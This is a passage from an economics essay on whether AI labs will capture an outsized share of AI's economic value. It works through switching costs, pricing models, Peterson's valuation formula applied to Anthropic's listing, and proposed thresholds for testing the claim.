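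AI labs face serious obstacles to capturing more of the gains. Business customers can insist on the right to take their data elsewhere, and OpenAI's store for applications built on ChatGPT has not succeeded. If a lab charges a fee for each complaint it handles, a customer might combine several problems into one complaint, or the lab might close complaints without solving them. Microsoft and Google can include AI in office software that companies already buy, so an independent lab may have to compete with a product that seems free.

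### What lock-in is worth

Switching costs let a lab charge more than its rivals, but they also limit how much more. If switching labs would cost a business $600,000 and the business plans three years ahead, its current lab can charge up to $200,000 a year more than a rival without losing the customer.

A lab that expects to earn an extra $600,000 from each locked-in customer can afford to offer new customers a discount of nearly that much. If several labs do this, they give away most of the profit from lock-in before they earn it. Lock-in therefore produces an economic profit mainly for a lab that can win customers more cheaply than its rivals, perhaps because it has a better product or entered the market first.

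The two largest labs compete partly through discounts. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI is more flexible. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a later report that OpenAI's discounts were drawing business from Anthropic. The software company Rippling moved coding work to OpenAI, and Replit, which makes programming tools, also received a discount. Both are large, technically skilled customers that can probably switch more easily than most.

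### Spellbook and the move into legal software

Legal work is an early test of what happens when labs enter their customers' markets. Spellbook makes software that drafts and reviews contracts inside Microsoft Word. Anthropic's *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude* presents the company as a successful customer. In May 2026, Anthropic released 12 legal tools, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) describes as a bid to become a major direct supplier to lawyers. According to Sacra, Forbes reported in November that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered contract review.

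The move shows that Anthropic could do little to keep Spellbook buying its models, as both sides of the debate would have predicted. It also shows that a lab that moves into applications gives the customers it competes with a reason to leave.

A lab that competes with an application maker it supplies may lose that company's business, so it needs to win enough of the final customers to make up for the loss. Suppose an application maker pays a lab $10 million a year for models that cost the lab $4 million to serve, and charges its own customers $30 million. If the application maker leaves, the lab loses $6 million a year. If the lab wins a third of the application maker's customers at the same prices, it gains $10 million a year in revenue. The lab comes out ahead if serving, selling to and supporting those customers costs less than $4 million a year.

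No public figures show whether Anthropic came out ahead in legal work. It is also unclear whether Spellbook left only because of the competition, since OpenAI was offering other customers large discounts at about the same time. OpenAI also competes with the legal software companies it supplies. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a version of its best model for legal work, although OpenAI also offered it to the legal software companies Harvey and Legora to build on. Microsoft followed in October, becoming the fourth large AI company to enter legal work in five months, by Ambrogi's count in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026). If every major lab sells legal software, an application maker has to buy from a competitor, but the labs' applications also have to compete with each other.

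Specialist application makers have not collapsed so far. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, reports that Harvey had over $400 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 3,000 customers, though this does not show how much profit it keeps after paying for models. Sacra's *Foundation Models Expand Legal Funnel*, based partly on an interview with Spellbook's chief executive, reports that publicity about Claude increased requests for demonstrations of Spellbook. The chief executive has an interest in saying so, but it is plausible that lawyers try a general assistant and then want something designed for contracts.

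Application makers can also protect themselves by using several labs. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract to supply the code editor Cursor, and proposed a November cut-off. OpenAI cited its distrust of Elon Musk's companies. This could have put an application maker with only one supplier out of business. But Gear Live (2026) reports that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's AI traffic, by its chief executive's account. Cursor had also built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight model.

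Labs and application makers together are taking a growing share of business budgets. In data from the procurement company Zip, AI providers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor received 8% of spending, according to The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software*. This figure combines labs with their customers, so it can't show which of them will keep the profit. It would be better evidence for Narayanan and Kapur's view if businesses kept renewing a lab's application, at a price well above its cost, after a rival offered an equally good one for less.

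### Fees for use and fees for access

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study what would happen if the labs' market power did become strong. In their theoretical model, a country imports AI from a single foreign supplier, so the fees it pays leave the country. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that the model also fits a country with its own AI companies if their profits do not spread through the economy.

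The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit a firm produces with AI, and an access fee that each firm pays once, however much it produces. A usage fee raises every firm's marginal cost, and firms pass the increase on to customers with their own mark-up. An access fee is a fixed cost, so it reduces the number of firms that can survive.

This example uses the model's equations with invented numbers. Consumers spend $1,000 on the products of an industry that uses AI. Each unit requires $6 of skilled labour plus the usage fee, and firms charge a mark-up of 1.25. Each firm pays $4 in fixed costs within the country, plus any access fee, and new firms enter until none earns an economic profit.

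| | Low usage fee | Higher usage fee | Low usage fee plus access fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage fee per unit | $2 | $4 | $2 |
| Access fee per firm | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| Price per unit | $10 | $12.50 | $10 |
| Units sold | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Number of firms | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Paid to skilled workers | $600 | $480 | $600 |
| Firms' domestic fixed costs | $200 | $200 | $160 |
| Paid to the AI supplier | $200 | $320 | $240 |

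The higher usage fee takes $120 from the industry's skilled workers, and consumers get a fifth less for their money. With the access fee, consumers buy as many units as before but have fewer firms to choose from. Total spending and wages are constant in the table, but in the full model both fees also reduce the country's income, so people have less to spend.

Firms can refuse to use AI if it costs too much, which limits what the supplier can charge. If a unit costs $12 to produce without AI and $6 in skilled labour with it, the supplier can charge a usage fee of at most $6. If the supplier also charges each firm a $1 access fee, the maximum usage fee drops to about $5.35. The limit falls further once most firms have adopted AI, because unskilled workers who lose their jobs push down wages elsewhere, making it cheaper to produce without AI. A government that caps only one of the fees may achieve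 little, since the supplier can raise the other.

In this model, unskilled workers' wages fall when AI replaces them, and a moderate increase in the price of AI can hurt them again by making products more expensive. The increase doesn't lead firms to hire any of them back, because each firm adopts AI either fully or not at all. How much these workers lose depends on whether other industries can employ them productively. Skilled workers may lose as well.

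The firms that use AI make no economic profit in any of the three columns, because anyone can start a similar firm. This is a problem for Garicano and Saa-Requejo's prediction that value will go to organisations that put AI to work. Those organisations will keep the value only if they have something that others cannot easily copy, as Teece's argument requires. Otherwise competition passes the gain on to their customers.

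Current prices look lower than a monopolist would charge. According to Sacra, Anthropic charges $20 per seat each month for its self-service enterprise plan, with a minimum of 20 seats, plus the usual price per token. The minimum access fee is therefore $4,800 a year, too little to stop many firms from operating. Athey and Scott Morton warn about what a single dominant lab could do, but they do not estimate how likely that is.

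### What customers keep

Nordhaus used the response of prices to productivity to estimate that innovators keep about 2.2% of the gain from an innovation. If a better method cuts the cost of a product by $1 and competition lowers the price by 93 cents, the producer keeps 7 cents, which is roughly his estimate for the first year.

A simplified calculation gives almost the same lifetime share. If an innovation is worth $1 a year forever, and money a year from now is worth 10% less than money today, the whole gain is worth $10 today. If the innovator's profits start at 7 cents a year and fade by 20% a year, they are worth about 23 cents today, or 2.3% of the gain. The table shows the innovator's lifetime share under other assumptions.

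| Profit fades each year by | Innovator starts with 7% of the gain | Innovator starts with 30% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 20% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 5% |

A lab with great pricing power might start with 30% of the gain. But rivals have often matched leading models within months, so the profit from any one model could fall by more than 50% a year. To keep a large share of the gain, a lab would need both a high starting share and a much longer lead than labs have had so far.

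In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised*, Nordhaus (2005) repeated the estimate for major industries and still found that producers kept only a tiny part of the gain. He attributes the 1990s bubble in technology shares to what he calls the alchemist fallacy, the belief that people who create something valuable will keep most of its value.

Nordhaus's method has limits beyond the uncertain rate of imitation. Profit margins also change for reasons unrelated to innovation, such as recessions. Official statistics often miss the value of entirely new products, so the innovators' true share may be even smaller. His data end in 2001, before most of today's largest technology companies became very profitable. The estimate also covers innovators of every kind, so for AI it would include chip makers as well as labs.

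Researchers can also estimate what users gain from a product by asking how much money they would need to give it up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They offered Americans a choice between keeping access for a month and accepting a payment to go without it. Users needed $98 on average to give up a month's access. Across about 82 million users, the gain was roughly $97 billion for 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had about $7 billion in revenue from generative AI in the United States that year. Even if all of that revenue had been profit, the companies would have captured only about 7% of the combined $104 billion in gains.

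The estimate is rough, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few keen users can raise the average a lot. It also leaves out what businesses gain. More importantly for the labs, it measures the value of having any generative AI at all. Someone who would want $98 to go a month without any generative AI might give up ChatGPT for $5 if Google's Gemini remained available. So each lab may have little power to raise its price even though the total is large.

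### A small share of a very large gain

A small share of the gain can still be a huge profit. World output is about $125 trillion a year. The table shows how many billions of dollars a year innovators as a group would earn if AI eventually raised world output by various amounts.

| Increase in world output | Yearly gain | Innovators keep 2.2% | Innovators keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,250 | 28 | 125 |
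| 5% | 6,250 | 138 | 625 |
| 10% | 12,500 | 275 | 1,250 |

At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia alone earns about $261 billion a year. If AI's innovators kept the average share of the gains that Nordhaus estimated, AI would have to raise world output by almost 10% for them to earn that much in total. Either the gains from AI will be very large, or its innovators will keep an unusually large share of them, or profits on this scale will not last.

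If AI raises world output by 10% and innovators keep 2.2% of the gain, the labs' profit depends on how much of that $275 billion goes to them rather than to the rest of the chain. With a tenth of it, they would earn about $28 billion a year between them. With 60%, they would earn $165 billion. Split equally among three labs, that would give each an economic profit of $55 billion a year, or 39% of the $141 billion that Anthropic has raised so far. This would be an excellent return for their investors, even though the labs would keep only 1.3% of what AI had added to world output.

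## Working out what the labs' share prices assume

Anthropic was roughly breaking even when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, yet the share price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Buyers were forecasting that it would capture a great deal of value, and they may be wrong. Their forecast can help test the claim only once someone works out how much revenue and profit it requires, and by when.

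The translation firm's owners invested $2 million, and in its larger year the firm makes an economic profit of $600,000. A buyer who expects that profit to last forever, and who could earn 10% elsewhere, would pay $8 million: $2 million for the capital and $6 million for the future economic profit. A buyer who expects an imitator in two years would pay only about $3 million for the same firm. If someone pays $8 million and the imitator arrives in two years, the buyer loses about $5 million, and the higher price has not increased the value the firm captures.

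Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing. The listing and a private sale of shares alongside it raised another $119.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Investors had then put in about $260 billion in total, so only future economic profit can justify the other $1.24 trillion of the price. At a 10% cost of capital, that is equivalent to $124 billion of economic profit a year forever, starting immediately, or almost half of the $275 billion that all of AI's innovators would share in the earlier example of a 10% rise in world output.

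If Anthropic earns exactly $124 billion a year, people who bought at the listing will get only a normal return, although the company will have earned an outsized return on the capital invested in it. A share price is an average over possible outcomes, so a 15% chance of being worth $10 trillion and an 85% chance of being worth nothing would also justify a $1.5 trillion valuation.

### Peterson's formula

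Instead of forecasting revenue to find out what a lab is worth, Peterson takes the price as given and solves for the revenue it requires in ten years. He starts from the labs' 2026 funding rounds, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. With a ten-year horizon, his formula is:

λP = Σ Rₜmₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ + q × R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰]

The sum covers the cash flows of years 1 to 10, and the second part is the value today of all the cash after that. Revenue grows by the same percentage every year, and the cash margin rises in a straight line:

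Rₜ = R₀ × (R₁₀/R₀)^(t/10) and mₜ = m₀ + (m₁₀ − m₀) × t/10

| Symbol | Meaning | Anthropic, reference case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Price of the whole company | $965 billion |
| λ | Part of the price that the business itself must justify | 1 |
| t | Year | 1 to 10 |
| R₀ | Yearly revenue at the start | $47 billion |
| R₁₀ | Yearly revenue in year ten | To be found |
| m₀ and m₁₀ | Cash margin at the start and in year ten | −10% and 25% |
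| r | Discount rate | 15% |
| g | Yearly growth after year ten | 2% |
| q | Part of the value after year ten to count | 1 |

The cash margin is the percentage of revenue left after operating costs, tax and investment, including the cost of training new models, so it is a much stricter measure than gross margin. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require. At 15%, $115 next year is worth $100 today.

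With these values, Anthropic's revenue has to reach $1.469 trillion in year ten. The next table shows where the $965 billion comes from, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Cash margin | Cash flow | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | −6.5% | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | 263 | 7.5% | 20 | 10 |
| 8 | 738 | 18% | 133 | 43 |
| 10 | 1,469 | 25% | 367 | 91 |
| Total for years 1 to 10 | | | 861 | 253 |
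| After year 10 | Grows 2% a year | 25% | Grows 2% a year | 712 |

Cash that arrives after year ten accounts for 74% of the value. For OpenAI, the same assumptions require revenue of $1.321 trillion, and cash after year ten accounts for 75%.

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by 41% a year for ten years, and OpenAI's by 49%. Both labs have recently grown much faster than that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, and that very few technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue have grown by more than 100% a year. Keeping up fast growth for a decade is much harder. In the tenth year alone, Anthropic would have to add $428 billion in revenue, almost as much as Nvidia would take in over a year at its latest quarterly rate. OpenAI's growth has already paused at least once. According to EconoTimes,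 its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier.

### The assumptions that matter most

The table gives the revenue required in year ten, in billions of dollars, when one or two of Peterson's assumptions change.

| Change from the reference case | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,321 | 1,469 |
| 10% discount rate | 571 | 638 |
| 40% cash margin in year ten | 797 | 879 |
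| Both of these | 347 | 386 |
| No positive cash flow until year seven | 1,440 | 1,634 |
| Half the value after year ten (q = 0.5) | 2,168 | 2,389 |

The discount rate matters so much because most of the cash is far in the future. For each dollar of cash flow in year ten, all later cash flows are together worth $1.94 today at a 15% rate and $4.92 at 10%. The higher rate seems to better suit a company whose customers can leave and whose compute contracts mostly cannot be cancelled. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, gives Anthropic a bond rating of BB+, just below investment grade.

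A 40% cash margin is also optimistic. By a similar measure, the business software company ServiceNow kept 34.5% of its 2025 revenue and the consulting firm Accenture kept 15.6%. A lab would have to beat ServiceNow's margin while spending far more to serve each customer and also paying to train new models.

Starting revenue hardly matters. Doubling it lowers the requirement by only 2% to 3%, so one excellent quarter does little to justify the price.

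How long the profits last matters far more. Suppose Anthropic's cash flow shrank by 20% a year after year ten, the rate at which Nordhaus assumed innovators' profits fade. Under Peterson's formula, Anthropic would then need about $3.25 trillion of revenue in year ten to justify its price, more than twice the reference figure. A lab that led for several years and then lost its advantage would therefore probably not justify that price.

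Phalippou (2026) objects in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* that in such valuations "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics". The range from $386 billion to $3.25 trillion, for one company at one price, supports him. But Peterson lists the combinations of revenue, margin and duration that would justify the price, rather than estimating what Anthropic is worth. People can later check whether the company achieved one of these combinations.

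Investors can check these assumptions before year ten, but the milestones depend on the assumed growth path. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculates that a $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. On Peterson's reference path, Anthropic's 2030 revenue would be only about $186 billion, because more of the growth comes later.

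### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The next day, the shares opened at $111.50, which valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at $97.17.

Peterson had already tested a $2 trillion valuation, which some investors were expecting. The table adds his formula's result for $1.5 trillion. Required revenue is in billions of dollars.

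| Anthropic's valuation | 15% discount rate, 25% margin | 10% discount rate, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (May funding round) | 1,469 | 386 |
| $1.5 trillion (offer price) | about 2,320 | about 610 |
| $2 trillion (first trades) | 3,119 | 820 |

These figures somewhat overstate what the business must earn, because the price also covers Anthropic's cash. If investors treat $250 billion of cash as separate from the business, the requirement at the offer price falls to about $1.9 trillion in the reference case.

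The share price has also moved too quickly to reflect a steady forecast. EconoTimes reports that the shares traded at roughly $82 in late November and above $110 a week later. In Peterson's reference case, that rise adds about $800 billion a year to the revenue required in year ten. The long-term economics of AI can hardly have changed that much in a week. Anthropic joined an index of large companies at about the same time, and funds that track an index have to buy its members regardless of price. Damodaran had predicted that investors would price the labs on measures such as run rates instead of valuing their future cash flows.

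Valuations are also hard to compare because they may count different numbers of shares. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a Chinese news item, gives a market value of $1.57 trillion on 3 December, when Anthropic's shares traded at $118.86. That is only slightly above the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering, although the share price had risen 43%. The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted value, which includes shares that the company may still have to issue, for instance to staff. It implies about 18 billion shares, while the $1.57 trillion implies about 13 billion. Counting all 18 billion, Anthropic was again worth over $2 trillion in December. Peterson's method should use the larger count, because the holders of the extra shares will also have a claim on the profit.

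Professional valuations differ widely. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports that Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, assuming its revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036, with $200 billion as his worst case and $1.5 trillion as his best. Peterson's reference case requires much more revenue for about the same valuation. The discount rate may explain most of the difference, since Peterson's formula also gives revenue of about $1 trillion if the rate is 10% and the margin 25%. Dina's *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.

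### How big the market would have to be

The next table compares the two labs' combined requirement with world output of about $125 trillion a year, the $1.04 trillion that the research company Gartner forecasts will be spent on AI software and services in 2026, and a hypothetical $5 trillion market in 2036. Peterson cites the Gartner forecast, and the 2036 figure is his own. His higher valuations are $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic.

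| | Funding rounds: 15% and 25% | Funding rounds: 10% and 40% | Higher valuations: 15% and 25% | Higher valuations: 10% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue in year ten | $2.79 trillion | $0.73 trillion | $5.37 trillion | $1.41 trillion |
| Share of today's world output | 2.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Multiple of 2026 AI spending | 2.7 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Share of a $5 trillion market | 56% | 15% | 107% | 28% |

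In the third column, the two labs would need to take in more money than customers spend. The higher valuations would then require a larger market, a better margin or income from elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has since lowered its target to $1.25 trillion, but if Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, the two labs would still need more than customers spend.

Spending on AI is a stricter comparison for the labs' required revenue than world output. The requirement looks modest next to world output, partly because revenue and output measure different things and partly because the revenue would have to come from a small part of the economy. The labs also receive only part of what final customers pay for AI. Suppose customers spend $5 trillion, application makers and other companies keep half, and the two labs take 80% of what reaches model providers. The labs would then receive $2 trillion,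 or 40% of the market, well short of the 56% in the first column.

Anthropic suggests a far larger market of $30 trillion. According to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026), such a figure can include the value of all the human work AI might replace. But competition could leave most of that value with customers.

### Income from sources other than model access

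Peterson uses "selling access" to cover subscriptions, business seats and payment per token. He also examined 61 public documents for signs of other income:

- OpenAI said in March 2026 that a trial of advertising had reached over $100 million in annual recurring revenue within six weeks.
- OpenAI's finance chief proposed licences and payment by result for scientific uses of its models.
- OpenAI owns part of Thrive Holdings, which runs accounting and IT services businesses, and controls a separate company that installs AI for customers.
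- Anthropic reportedly bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up.

The form of payment can matter more than the price of the model. Suppose a drug company spends $5 million on tokens while developing a medicine, and for ten years the medicine brings in $2 billion a year in sales and $800 million in profit.

| What the lab receives | Total over ten years |
|---|---|
| Payment for tokens | $5 million |
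| Tokens, plus $50 million if regulators approve the medicine | $55 million |
| Tokens, plus a royalty of 3% of sales | $605 million |
| A quarter of the profit, as part-owner | $2 billion |

A part-owner also has to pay its share of development costs, including those of medicines that fail. A lab can demand a royalty only if the drug company needs that particular lab. If three labs have equally useful models, the drug company will choose one that charges only for tokens.

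There is still little public evidence of such income. An automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks ran experiments proposed by OpenAI's GPT-5, and the partners reported a 40% cut in the cost of producing one protein. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but neither company has said whether OpenAI gets any of the proceeds. The robot maker Figure dropped OpenAI's models and built its own, so it can keep the gains without paying an AI lab.

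Services alone would not fill the gap. Accenture produced $10.9 billion in cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of the yearly cash flow that either lab needs at the end of Peterson's reference path. A venture's revenue can also overstate the lab's gain, because a lab that owns part of a venture receives only its share of the profit.

### Profit that token prices and market shares would miss

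A lab can also keep its best models for its own use. It could use them to build better models, which Mowshowitz considers the core of Anthropic's business plan. The gain would appear later, as higher sales or lower costs. A lab could instead use a model to develop medicines or materials to sell. Isomorphic Labs, which began inside Google DeepMind, already has its own drug candidates.

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on models, and one lab receives $40 billion of it. The lab spends $20 billion on compute to serve its customers. It then moves half of that compute to its own drug research and sells half as many tokens at the same price.

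| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's token sales | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| Lab's share of all token sales | 40% | 25% |
| Price per token | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Token sales ÷ the same $20 billion of compute | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the research eventually yields medicines that earn $50 billion a year after all their other costs, the lab will be $30 billion a year better off than if it had kept selling the tokens, even though it now appears to be losing its customers and its mark-up. Data from a marketplace such as OpenRouter would not include those earnings, because they don't come from token sales.

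A lab's accounts would include its share of profits from ventures, but not always as revenue. Profit from a minority stake usually appears as investment income, below the operating result. A fair measure of value capture would therefore add the lab's share of its ventures' profits to its operating profit, but exclude gains that come only from a rise in the ventures' share prices. Those profits might also take a long time to appear, since a medicine often takes ten years or more to go from discovery to sale.

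## Setting the results that would refute the pattern

The claim that AI labs will capture an outsized share of economic value can be tested only with a deadline and with thresholds fixed before the results are in. Without a deadline, an investor can always point to profits that have yet to arrive, such as those from a medicine ten years away from sale. The claim must also be compared with rival explanations, because a result counts against one explanation mainly when another explains it better.

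### Four accounts of where the profit goes

In the superstar account, scale gives the leading labs a lasting profit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes a version of this in its model. Anyone can rent similar chips, so competition pushes down the return on compute, but labs can still charge a mark-up for their trained models and brands. The paper concedes that this profit is "prospective rather than realised" and depends on the market staying concentrated.

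A lab's high profits could also be temporary, lasting only until its rivals catch up or get enough compute to take on more customers. For the first year or two, temporary profits are hard to tell apart from lasting ones.

Suppliers of chips and data centres could take the profit instead of the labs. The labs would have good products and willing customers, but the suppliers would charge enough to absorb the gain. This would contradict the assumption that competition pushes down the return on compute, and Nvidia's 56% net margin in late 2026 supports this possibility for now.

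Competition could instead pass the gain to customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, published in April 2026, describes a "commodity trap" in which open-weight models drive prices towards marginal cost while the labs' fixed costs stay very high. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than three times its first-quarter revenue, so customers were not yet treating its models as a commodity.

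### Observations that decide little

Fast revenue growth fits all four accounts, because customers may rush to buy a useful product whether or not its maker profits. High valuations reflect what investors expect. Private valuations are especially weak evidence because outsiders often cannot see the terms of the deal, the quality of the revenue or the compute commitments, as *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out. The paper suggests checking whether a valuation requires an implausible market share or margin, which is more useful than arguing whether the price is too high.

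A high gross margin may only cover the cost of training and staff, as it did for the translation firm in its smaller year. Labs would invest heavily if they expected lasting profit, but they would also do so if each was only trying to avoid falling behind. A lab may have a low labour share just because it owns its computers.

The number of competitors is weak evidence for or against the pattern. The OECD found 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, but two of those 47 could still earn nearly all the revenue.

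### Observations that separate the accounts

| Observation | Lasting profit from scale | Temporary profit | Suppliers take the profit | Competition passes it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per model generation, after paying for its successor | Positive and stays positive | Positive, then disappears | About zero | About zero |
| Mark-up once compute is plentiful | Holds | Falls sharply | Rises, because compute gets cheaper | Just covers training and overhead |
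| Premium over a rival's model six months behind | Large and steady | Large, then shrinks | Any size | Small |
| Leader's revenue share after three years | Mostly kept | Mostly lost | Either | Often lost |
| Labs' return on capital | Above its cost for many years | Above its cost for a few years | Near or below its cost, while suppliers earn more | Near its cost |
| Suppliers' prices when contracts renew | Labs bargain them down | Fall when the shortage ends | Rise with the labs' revenue | Fall towards suppliers' own costs |

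No single row is enough to tell all four accounts apart. For example, if labs make no money on each generation, the money could be going to either suppliers or customers, and prices at contract renewal would help show which.

### Proposed thresholds

The numbers in the next table are proposals. No regulator or research group has adopted them, and reasonable people would choose somewhat different ones. Setting them before 2027 matters more than getting them exactly right.

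| Test | Result that counts against lasting profit | Window | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per generation | Under 10% of revenue, averaged over three generations | Models released 2028–2030 | Labs' annual accounts |
| Mark-up after the shortage | Under 2 for four quarters in a row | From the end of the shortage to 2030 | Accounts, plus the cost of serving |
| Premium over six-month-old quality | Under 4 times the price per finished task, in most quarters | 2027–2029 | Price lists and benchmark costs |
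| Persistence of share | The leader in 2027 keeps less than half of its revenue share | 2027–2030 | Accounts and spending surveys |
| Return on capital | Under 15% a year for the labs as a group | 2027–2033 | Accounts and funding announcements |
| Contract renewals | Suppliers take over half of any rise in labs' revenue per unit of compute | 2028–2032 | Contracts and suppliers' accounts |

The starting point for Anthropic is its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. As a listed company, Anthropic must now also publish quarterly and annual reports.

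The profit-per-generation test subtracts the cost of training a model's successor, because a lab that doesn't train one soon has nothing to sell. Suppose a model brings in 40 over its life, costs 16 to serve and needs 6 for staff and other overhead. Subtracting its own training cost of 5 leaves a profit of 13. Subtracting its successor's training cost of 15 instead leaves 3, or 7.5% of revenue. Charging for a much larger successor is harsh on a lab that is still growing quickly, so the test averages three generations and starts in 2028.

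The 10% threshold is well above the 2% to 4% that airlines typically keep and well below ServiceNow's cash margin of 34.5%. Outsiders can approximate the result from a lab's yearly operating profit, since labs generally record training costs as they spend the money. Anthropic made about 8% in the third quarter of 2026, excluding its charge for donations.

*Mark-up after the shortage.* At a mark-up of 2, half of revenue is left after the cost of serving. Anthropic's expenses other than compute took 45% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a lower mark-up would have left it almost nothing for training. Overhead should shrink relative to sales as labs grow, so 2 is a fairly strict standard. The compute shortage can count as over once, for two quarters, compute rented at short notice has cost no more than compute under multi-year contracts. If that hasn't happened by the end of 2030, the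 test has no result.

The threshold for the premium over six-month-old quality has to allow for falling costs. At Epoch AI's rate, the price of a given benchmark score falls by 47% a quarter, to 28% of its starting level after six months. A new model sold at its predecessor's old price would therefore cost 3.6 times as much as a model of six-month-old quality, even if every lab sold at cost. Only a larger gap suggests that a lab is charging for its lead.

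Existing measures of the premium are not good enough for this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites average prices on OpenRouter that are about eight times higher for closed models than for open ones, and attributes the gap to reliability, integration and the cost of switching. But these prices are averaged across models of all ages and measured per token, not per finished task.

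*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures price against quality for 318 models and finds only two of them efficient, both priced at $0.01 per million tokens. By its measure, Anthropic's models should cost about 4% of what they do. The method assumes that quality should rise in proportion to price, so a model at $1 would need 100 times the quality of one at $0.01 to be equally efficient. Hardly any good model could meet that standard, so the result is weak evidence about market power.

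The premium also has to apply to enough work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, finds that businesses with critical tasks pay high prices while hobbyists choose cheap models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which the best closed models are profitable but only a minority of customers buy them. In that scenario, a leading training run costs $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. If a lab could afford to spend a quarter of its revenue on training runs, it would need $72 billion in annual sales to fund one $18 billion run each year. The test should therefore use tasks that make up at least half of customers' spending.

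A leader fails the test of persistence if it keeps less than half of its starting market share after three years. Nordhaus assumed that innovators' profits fade by 20% a year. A market share that faded at that rate would fall to 51% of its starting level in three years, so a leader that keeps less than half is doing no better than the average innovator. OpenAI's share of its combined revenue with Anthropic halved between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so OpenAI would already have failed this test.

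A 15% return on capital is five points above a 10% cost of capital and is the higher of the two rates at which Peterson discounts the labs' future cash. A 15% return on the roughly $260 billion that investors have put into Anthropic would be $39 billion a year. The calculation should use the money invested, not the market value of the shares, and should include the money lost in labs that fail.

Contract renewals can show how much of a lab's added revenue goes to its suppliers. Suppose a lab earns $5 from customers for each hour it uses a chip and pays the supplier $2. When the contract renews, the lab earns $7 and the supplier charges $3.50. The supplier has taken $1.50 of the extra $2, or 75%. Half is the natural dividing line, since two equally strong bargainers would split the increase evenly. Peterson notes that OpenAI has to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap.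 If OpenAI has to agree to a similar share from 2031, that would favour the supplier account.

### What would refute each claim

"AI labs are superstar firms" is a claim about individual companies. It fails if, by the end of 2030, no lab has both kept at least half of its 2027 revenue share and held a mark-up of 2 or more once compute is plentiful. It also fails if smaller labs have mark-ups as high as those of the largest labs when both count costs the same way, because scale would then not explain the mark-up.

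The claim that AI labs capture an outsized share is about the labs as a group, so it doesn't matter which of them leads. It fails if the group's return is under 15% a year from 2027 to 2033. It also fails if the labs get both less than a third of the chain's economic profit and less than 5% of the total gain from AI. A third is clearly more than the quarter each layer would get if the chain's four layers, from chip maker to application maker, split the profit equally. The 5% is more than twice the 2.2% that the average innovator keeps, by Nordhaus's estimate.

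Either claim could be true without the other. Two labs that kept trading the lead would not be lasting superstars, but together they might keep an outsized share. A single lab could also keep its customers and a high mark-up while its compute suppliers took most of the chain's profit.

By themselves, the remaining tests don't refute either claim. They help explain why a claim failed, for instance by showing whether suppliers or customers ended up with the money.

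### Trials on five older industries

Web search and online retail ended up with dominant firms, while airlines, memory chips and the fibre-optic networks of the 1990s are the usual examples of industries that did not. Anyone who predicted the outcome from the early figures would have been badly wrong in all five cases.

| Industry | Early figures | Later result |
|---|---|---|
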